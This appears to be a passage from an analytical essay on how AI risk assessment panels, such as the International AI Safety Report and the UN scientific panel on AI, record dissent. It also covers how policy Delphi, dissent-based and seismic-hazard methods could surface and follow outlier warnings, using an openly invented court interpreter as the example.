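The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio appoints the writers and has the final say over scope, content and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations, comments on drafts and must meet at least twice for each report. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, and if they fail, Bengio decides. The panel then sees a nearly final version, and members who still disagree may have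 their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how this worked for the second report, which more than 30 people wrote. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel then reviewed a combined draft, as did a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. The writers incorporated the feedback "where appropriate". The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writing team had full discretion over the content.

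The IPCC gives governments far more power than the AI report does. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, explain that 195 governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This gives governments a stake in the result, but they may also soften the text. No government can strike a warning from the AI report, but much depends on one chair's judgement, and a panel member's only formal power over the published text is the option of a footnote.

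Most of the disagreement in these reports appears without names. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. The interim version states that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Readers learn from such sentences that a dispute exists and what the positions are, but not how many experts hold each one.

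Bengio himself can add a view at the last moment. Writing on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than earlier ones. Bengio added a signed note before the main findings, admitting that he was among the experts who had recently thought one of these results out of reach. He asked readers to bear the new results in mind when reading the risk assessments. Such a note is a good way to include late information without reopening the whole text. A panel member who learned of a new hazard that month could have asked for a footnote, but had no right to add a note at the front.

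### Ireland's two objections

The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) records objections from one country's nominee. Its "Differing views" section, just before the glossary, contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, one of 32 panel members.

In the first recorded dissent in this series, Seoighe objected that the tone was "excessively negative". The text does state that the future of AI is not fixed, but he feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and would pay less attention to the report. A dissent procedure doesn't and shouldn't favour warnings over objections that a report is too alarming.

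In his second note, on omissions, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the circulation of information. He also asked for them to cover human rights assessments, which developers can use to reduce risks before they build a system, and called their absence a significant omission.

Both notes include reasons, though each is only a few lines long. No reply from Bengio or the writers appears beside them, so readers can't tell whether the writers considered and rejected the points or ran out of time. In his note in the same document, Bengio acknowledged that the short schedule had left many important issues unaddressed.

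The contents page of the 2025 report lists a section on the manipulation of public opinion but none on human rights or education, which may be discussed under other headings. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced AI systems. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and pointed to a new United Nations panel as the place for broader concerns such as human rights. An objection about a missing topic can therefore lapse without an answer when the scope changes.

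The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no section of differing views, though the rules also allow differing views in footnotes. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still states that members can have dissenting views noted.

If few members use the option, they may be broadly satisfied, or they may find the option unattractive. The notes carry the member's name and country, and some members work for the governments that nominated them. A civil servant may hesitate to publish a personal objection that other governments could take for national policy. The editors could give the member's field of expertise instead of the name and country, as with comments in a Delphi study.

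Members can also leave, and their departure alone doesn't show why. The 2025 panel included a nominee from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 report lists the other 32 countries and organisations from the year before, but not the United States. No reason appears beside the list, so the absence can't be taken as an objection to any particular finding.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members began a three-year term in February 2026, and it must report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.

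The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's task as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. It presents its contents as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This disclaimer makes the report easier to sign, because a member with one objection doesn't have to block it. But readers can't tell from the disclaimer which statements a member disputed. If 39 members agreed with a finding about loss of control over AI systems and one thought it badly wrong, the disclaimer would be the same as if all 40 had agreed.

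The disclaimer doesn't explain how a member could register a specific objection, and the contents page lists no section for differing views. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments wanted UN staff to provide administrative and logistical support, not to drive decisions about working procedures or report content. If the members control those decisions, they could adopt a dissent procedure before the 2027 report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the first report also leaves open how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

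Before the UN created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed more definite rules, including notes of dissenting opinions. An advisory council would aim for consensus on the final report, but could approve or amend it by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

Under a strict consensus, any member can remove a warning, but no member can add one alone. Suppose each of 40 members has an independent 5% chance of finding a particular warning unacceptable. The chance that none of them objects is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Under a two-thirds rule, the warning would almost certainly survive. Real members bargain over the wording, so many warnings would survive a strict consensus in a weaker form. However, a two-thirds rule lets a majority outvote the only member who understands a hazard. The Oxford group's combination of a vote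 and a note makes sense because it prevents one member from deleting a warning and keeps a warning on record if the majority rejects it.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other panel members have written for the International AI Safety Report or advised on it. Some overlap is expected because governments want experienced scientists for both, but it makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

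### How the two sets of rules compare

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter a dissent | Members of the Expert Advisory Panel, but not the writers, senior advisers or outside reviewers | The disclaimer allows members to disagree but gives no procedure for recording it |
| Are reasons printed? | The rules allow a note but don't require reasons; the two notes of 2024 gave brief ones | The disclaimer gives no individual objections or reasons |
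| Must anyone return to the dissent? | No such duty in the 2024 rules | The introduction promises regular updates, but no reply to particular objections |

The first row excludes many of the people most likely to notice something unusual. A specialist who reviews one chapter of the International AI Safety Report may know more about its subject than any government's nominee, but can only submit comments, which the writers may reject. Opening the appendix to all 100-plus contributors could make it long and repetitive, but the editors could limit each note to a paragraph and ask for a mechanism and some evidence.

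The last row may be the easiest to improve. Each new edition could list the earlier objections and add a sentence on what has happened since. In 2025, that would have meant answering two notes. The UN's preliminary report did eventually answer some of Seoighe's requests, in a sense, with sections on human rights, democracy and education. Nothing suggests that his note prompted those sections, and a reader of the AI safety reports would have to know about the UN panel to find them.

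A duty to reply would also expose bad objections. If a member had predicted a disaster within a year and nothing had happened, the next edition would record that. Revisiting the issue helped in the IPCC's ice-sheet dispute. The IPCC had to assess sea level again in every major report, and by 2021 it had new models and a better way to present the extreme case.

### Recording a dispute and discovering a hazard

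The IPCC already knew about the ice-sheet hazard when it wrote its 2007 report. Mercer had published his warning, other scientists had responded to it, and satellites had measured the glaciers. The IPCC had trouble deciding what to print about the hazard, and a footnote or a separate line can solve that problem. Neither helps with a hazard that isn't yet in the literature, because an assessment starts from published research.

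The UK government's rules define the AI reports as syntheses of scientific literature. They allow high-quality sources that haven't passed peer review, but a writer still needs something to cite. The early reports had no separate entry for delusions linked to chatbots, although Østergaard had already published his warning. By July 2026, papers and cases had accumulated on both this hazard and interactions between AI agents. The UN panel could then point to severe mental health incidents, including deaths, linked to chatbots that reinforce whatever their users believe, and it also mentioned new risks from interactions between agents.

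The court interpreter has published nothing, so the writers would have no reason to look for the hazard she has noticed. They sometimes ask for outside contributions, and in 2024 Bengio invited companies and civil society organisations to send evidence for the next edition. A panel member can also record dissent in a note, which the rules don't require to cite a published source. If the interpreter persuaded her country's nominee that smooth translations were harming asylum seekers, he could ask for a footnote about the harm.

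## Panels designed to expose disagreement and follow outliers

A footnote lets a panel member object when a report is nearly finished. In a policy Delphi, the organisers look for objections starting with the first questionnaire, to find out where members disagree and why. Murray Turoff introduced this kind of study in 1969 and describes it in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book.

Earlier Delphi studies had mostly put technical questions to similar experts. Turoff defined a policy issue as "one for which there are no experts, only informed advocates and referees". Organisers of a policy Delphi try to bring out the strongest opposing views, with the evidence for each, and leave the decision to whoever commissioned the study. AI risks raise both factual questions, such as whether translation software makes judges doubt asylum seekers, and policy questions, such as how much of this harm a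 government should tolerate.

### How a policy Delphi works

The panel has to define the issue, list the options, take positions, explain its disagreements, judge the explanations and then reconsider the options. Turoff estimates this would take five rounds on paper. Most organisers manage with three or four by writing the obvious issues and options themselves and letting members add to them. He admits members' additions then get less thorough treatment than the organisers' items. A policy Delphi can therefore start from a list written by its organisers too, and the interpreter's hazard would then reach the other members a round late.

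Turoff recommends four scales. Members rate options on two of them and the arguments for and against those options on the other two.

| Scale | What members rate | Highest rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Options | Very desirable | Very undesirable |
| Feasibility | Options | Definitely feasible | Definitely unfeasible |
| Importance | Arguments | Very important | Unimportant |
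| Confidence | Arguments | Certain | Unreliable |

Probability is not among the four, though organisers can ask about it later for the few options that matter most. Separate scales for importance and confidence would help the interpreter. Her colleagues could rate her claim as very important but risky to rely on, meaning it would matter a great deal if true, but they can't tell whether it is. On a single severity scale, they would probably give it a low number, just as they would for a hazard they had examined and found harmless.

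The scales have no neutral point because Turoff wanted members to think an issue through until they could take a side. Members can still answer "no judgment". If the interpreter's 29 colleagues all did so, the result would be one high rating and 29 abstentions. On an ordinary five-point scale, their ignorance would produce a median of 2 or 3.

After each vote, the organisers point out which items split the panel, which drew answers from across the whole scale, and which only a few members felt able to judge. They ask for comments on these items and, if there is time, let everyone read the comments before voting again. Turoff noticed that members with strong views often assume at first that their opponents don't understand the problem. They start to answer the other side carefully only in the third round, after a few explanatory comments have failed to persuade anyone. He also advises inviting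 a couple of people who regularly come up with unexpected ideas.

He describes a measure, proposed by Schneider, for finding items that divide subgroups. The organisers calculate the difference between the average ratings of each pair of subgroups, then add these up. If court staff give a hazard an average of 8, developers 3 and officials 4, the score is 5 + 4 + 1, or 10. This works well when a whole profession disagrees with the others. But if the interpreter is one of five court staff, and she gives a 9 while the other four give a 3, their average is 4.2. If the other groups' averages stay the same, the score is only 2.4.

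### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself. They invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second. Twelve answered both, so the panel had 29 members. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and only three came from industry.

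In the first round, the experts rated how probable and how desirable various developments were and ranked lists of issues. They could explain each answer in a comment box. To find disagreement, the researchers compared the numerical answers with the comments and sorted the comments into themes and opposing views.

The experts' comments revealed a division that their ratings had hidden. The 22 experts rated the risks from AI over the next two decades on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean was 3.95, the standard deviation was 0.65, and 18% chose the top rating, "extreme". These figures imply that four experts chose "extreme", 13 "significant" and five "moderate". So 77% considered the risks at least significant, and a consensus study with a 75% threshold would have reported agreement. But Ojanen and colleagues found that some experts meant harm to society in the near or medium term, while others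 meant long-term threats to human survival. A government that read only the consensus wouldn't know which danger the panel wanted it to prepare for.

The panel also split over whether international cooperation on AI should focus primarily on the risks and safety of the most advanced systems. The median answer was 2 ("disagree") and the mean was 2.68. Only two sets of answers from 19 people fit the published mean, standard deviation and quartiles. In both, ten or eleven members disagreed, six or seven agreed, and only two chose the middle answer, the one closest to the mean. A consensus study might have reported only that the panel leaned against the idea, or listed it as unresolved. One member saw merit on both sides, calling talk of safety partly reductive but also a framework that could make international cooperation possible.

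Another question shows how a neutral option can make a panel look more united than it is. When asked how desirable it would be to severely restrict ever larger AI models because of safety concerns, ten experts said it would be desirable, five said it would be undesirable, and six were neutral. The researchers measured consensus by combining neighbouring answers, so they grouped the six neutral experts with eight of the ten in favour and reported low consensus, "desirable to neutral". When asked how probable such restrictions were, nine experts chose "unlikely" and nine chose "neutral", which the researchers classed as high consensus. Turoff's scales would have made the neutral experts either take a side or say that they couldn't judge.

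Asking about probability and desirability separately proved useful. Eighteen of 21 experts wanted strong international bodies or treaties on AI by the end of the decade, but only six of 22 thought them likely. If the researchers had asked for a single priority rating, they could not have told whether an expert who gave a low one opposed the idea or just thought it unlikely to happen.

The organisers wrote the questions themselves, drawing on background research, and tested them with experts in Brussels in October 2023. In the first round they asked whether the panel saw other major risks, but the appendix doesn't include the answers, so readers can't check whether anyone named a hazard that the questionnaire had missed.

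The study also couldn't follow an individual's view over time. In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked new questions about policy and gave participants only general findings from the first. They acknowledge that this departs from established practice. Their reasons are understandable: they had collected many comments, they wanted to widen the range of options, and seven of the 19 people in the second round were new. But the experts who disagreed about the risks never got to answer each other's arguments.

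### How to follow an outlier

To find out what happens to an unusual view, organisers need to put the same question to the same people again. They can start with the classical method of asking members whose ratings fall outside the middle half to give their reasons. If 29 members rate the interpreter's hazard 2 and she rates it 5, the middle half is all 2s, so they would ask only her.

The organisers then return her reasons to the whole panel, in her own words and without her name. Members should be able to reply to a specific reason as well as change their rating. PH Gmünd's *Delphi variants* describes the argumentative Delphi, in which the organisers are more interested in the reasoning behind members' ratings than in agreement.

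In each later round, the organisers record whether the outlier keeps their answer, changes it or leaves the panel. As the feedback experiments showed, members may change their answers without being persuaded, and those with extreme views may be more likely to drop out. The organisers therefore need to ask a different question in each case.

| What the outlier does | What the organisers ask | What they publish |
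|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rating | Has anyone answered your reasons? | The minority view, its reasons and the best reply |
| Moves towards the group | Which argument changed your mind? | That argument, or a note that the member gave none |
| Leaves the panel | Did you run out of time or lose confidence in the process? | The last rating and reasons, marked as unresolved |

Finally, the organisers check the histogram for a second peak, to see whether a group or only one person holds the unusual view. If a third of the panel holds it, they can ask each side to write the strongest argument for its view, but if only one person does, they need to find someone outside the panel who can check it.

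### What dissent-based analysis has found

Some researchers have made disagreement the main output of a Delphi study. Steinert presented this approach as a tool for exploratory research in *A dissensus based online Delphi approach* (2009). For *A dissent-based approach for multi-stakeholder scenario development* (2013), Warth, von der Gracht and Darkow surveyed 140 experts on the future of electric vehicles and used their disagreements to develop scenarios.

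In *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021) explain how they checked their own survey for dissent with a set of tests they credit to Warth and colleagues. In spring 2020, they asked 110 experts how COVID-19 would affect European football. The experts rated 15 statements and could write arguments for and against each one in separate boxes.

The researchers tested whether removing the outliers would bring the panel to consensus on more statements, and found no significant effect. They checked the histograms for two peaks and found little sign of opposing camps. They also compared four occupational groups and found some differences, several of them only marginally significant. Comparing four groups in pairs on 15 statements takes 90 tests, and four or five of those would probably be significant at the usual 5% level even if the groups held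 identical views. A difference between groups is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to read their comments.

A fourth test corrects for wishful thinking, since people tend to rate developments they want as more likely. On an AI panel, it might show that developers give lower probabilities to the hazards they would least like to be responsible for.

These tests find disagreement that an average would hide, but they were not designed for the interpreter's situation. Removing outliers shows whether they affected the group's result, but not whether they were right, and one person on a panel of 110 hardly ever affects the result. To compare stakeholder groups reliably, Beiderbeck and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 members in each, far more court interpreters than any AI panel is likely to recruit. They do advise reading what outliers write, because an odd rating may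 come with a valuable insight or may only mean that someone misread the statement.

### A sample outlier record

The organisers could keep a short record of each unusual claim that still stands after panellists first exchange reasons. The example below is based on the invented interpreter.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Translation software makes honest asylum testimony sound rehearsed, so judges believe it less |
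| Support on the panel | One of 30 members; she rated it 5 in both rounds, against a median of 2 |
| Mechanism | The software removes pauses, repetitions and self-corrections, and judges take smooth speech as a sign of preparation |
| Evidence so far | Her own observations in court, with no systematic count |
| Best objection | Judges may have doubted these applicants for other reasons, such as inconsistent dates |
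| Who could check it | Interpreters at other courts, asylum judges, researchers with access to recordings |
| What would raise concern | Other interpreters report the same pattern, or judges find the same testimony less credible in a smooth version |
| What would lower concern | Judges find both versions equally credible, or the software that courts use keeps the hesitations |
| Review date | 31 March 2027, or sooner if more courts adopt such software |

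The panel can use the record to decide what to do next, which it can't do with a rating of 5. The easiest check is to call other interpreters, but a few calls aren't enough. If one interpreter in five has noticed the problem, there is about a 33% chance that none of the first five called will have noticed it. With 15 calls, that chance falls to about 4%.

An experiment would be more convincing but much more expensive. Researchers could give judges the same testimony in either a smooth or a hesitant translation, chosen at random. If judges believed 60% of the hesitant versions, the researchers would need nearly 400 judgments of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% for the smooth ones. It would make sense to call the interpreters first and pay for the experiment only if some of them recognise the problem.

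The review date keeps the record from becoming a permanent list of suspicions. If nobody has found supporting evidence by that date, the organisers can close the entry and publish the reason.

### How earthquake studies treat an extreme expert

Engineers at nuclear plants need to know how often an earthquake might shake the ground hard enough to cause damage. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each asked experts to help estimate this for sites in the eastern United States, and the two studies' average estimates differed greatly. In the Livermore study, one of the five experts on ground motion used a model that produced much higher results than the others, and the average depended heavily on whether the analysts included that model.

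The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published guidelines in 1997 to prevent such problems. Under the guidelines, a study should represent the "center, body and range" of the views that the informed technical community would hold. The center is the best estimate, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range includes the less likely values that informed people still take seriously.

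The guidelines separate two roles that most panels combine. Each expert serves both as a proponent, who argues for a particular model and answers colleagues' questions about it, and as an evaluator, who must weigh all the models, including those of rivals. Someone with an extreme model can therefore defend it fully, but the panel doesn't have to give it a fixed share of the result. If only 1% of seismologists accept a model but one of them sits on a panel of five, weighting the members equally would give that model 20% of the total.

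On an AI panel, the rule would stop a lone expert from dominating an average. But it could also suppress a novel hazard, because a community that has never heard of it has no views to represent. In guidance from 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced the reference to the informed community's views with "technically defensible interpretations". We think this wording suits AI hazards better, because a claim that only one person has made can still be defensible, provided she can explain the mechanism and answer questions.

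### Can language models help?

Following outliers requires reading and comparing many comments. Organisers already use language models for some of this work. For example, the study of 272 experts used AI-generated summaries. Two proposals from 2025 would give the models a larger role.

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, combine a small panel of senior experts, a human facilitator and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini helps prepare the questions and gives its own answers based on published evidence. Google employed both researchers and funded the study, which covered health and fitness.

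They began by asking Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus documents, using only sources from before each document. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 items (95%) in the results section, but on 84% of 32 items in the discussion. Despite the restriction on sources, Gemini may still have seen the conclusions in its training data.

They then gave 20 questions about insomnia to six sleep specialists and to Gemini. Gemini's answer was on the same side as the majority's for 19 of them. The exception was a question about a newer class of sleeping drugs. The specialists gave mixed ratings and worried about the lack of long-term data, while Gemini endorsed the drugs without reservation. Gemini also never gave reasons based on practical experience, which is often the source of unusual warnings.

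In the last phase, two panels of six senior experts answered questions about endurance and strength training. Speed and Metwally concluded that six people were enough, because the sixth added no new kind of reasoning. That test is sensible for well-studied training advice, but if 2% of experts know about a hazard, a panel of six has only an 11% chance of including anyone who knows about it.

The researchers didn't test whether rare views survive, and some of their choices could make their survival less likely. In the strength study, they classed 94 of 159 items as "conditional consensus", meaning the experts' ratings varied but the facilitator judged their reasons compatible. This preserves more detail than an average does, but it lets one person decide that the experts don't really disagree. In the endurance study, the form had 36 places where experts could propose their own alternatives,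 but the main result of 92% consensus covers only the 143 statements written in advance. The researchers also analysed less experienced participants separately, and warned that giving them equal weight would have diluted the result.

Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, replaced the human panel with one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, which played experts with randomly chosen nationalities, education and careers. The simulated experts discussed the future of generative AI for five rounds, and the researchers repeated the exercise three times.

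Simulated experts don't tire or drop out, and the researchers automatically deleted questions that were too similar to others, which helps unusual questions survive. But they based each new round's questions on the average answers rather than the most disputed ones. The simulated experts also share the same training data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between people with different experience. A model assigned the role of a court interpreter also has no access to what a real interpreter saw last month.

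We think language models are more useful for finding rare comments than for replacing the people who write them. A model could search every comment for mentions of the same hazard under different headings, or list the points that only one person has made. Organisers could test this by planting 20 rare but plausible warnings among several hundred real comments and counting how many the model finds. Even if it found all 20, its true miss rate for such warnings could still be as high as 14%, so panel members should always be able to read the original comments.

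### Costs, tactics and fringe views

Following every outlier would take too much work on a large panel. In the study of 272 experts, each rated about eight risks, giving nearly 2,200 severity ratings. About half of all ratings can lie outside the middle half, so the classical rule could produce more than 1,000 requests for reasons. Organisers could instead ask only the two highest and two lowest raters of each risk for reasons, which would require 96 explanations for 24 risks. They would miss some good reasons unless they also let any member volunteer one.

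If unusual ratings get extra attention, some members will exaggerate. A campaigner might rate every hazard as catastrophic, and a company's employee might rate the hazards of the company's product as negligible. Members of a policy Delphi are expected to argue for their interests, so organisers should base extra attention on what members can explain. Anyone can give an extreme rating, but it is harder to invent a mechanism, name independent people who could check it, and state in advance what evidence would count against it. Organisers should also ask members to declare financial interests.

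Explaining an unusual view can reveal who holds it. Ojanen and colleagues quote experts by number, and list each expert's professional category and the rounds they answered. Respondent 22, who called the EU's AI Act too complex, was one of two industry members in the first round. Someone who knew which two companies had taken part would have an even chance of guessing the critic's employer. Turoff advises organisers to set up the panel so that even they can't match answers to names, but then they couldn't ask an outlier a follow-up question. A person outside the team could keep the list of names and forward the questions. The interpreter would have to approve any description of her work before the other members saw it, since "the member who works in court" might identify her.

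Publishing an outlier's claim may also make a weak idea look respectable. A newspaper could report that an expert panel had "identified" a hazard that 29 of its 30 members doubt. Using the SSHAC distinction between range and weight, organisers can publish the claim as part of the range, along with the number of supporters and the best objection, but leave it out of the main ranking. If publishing a record early could harm people or give attackers ideas, they can keep it private until someone has made a first, quick check.
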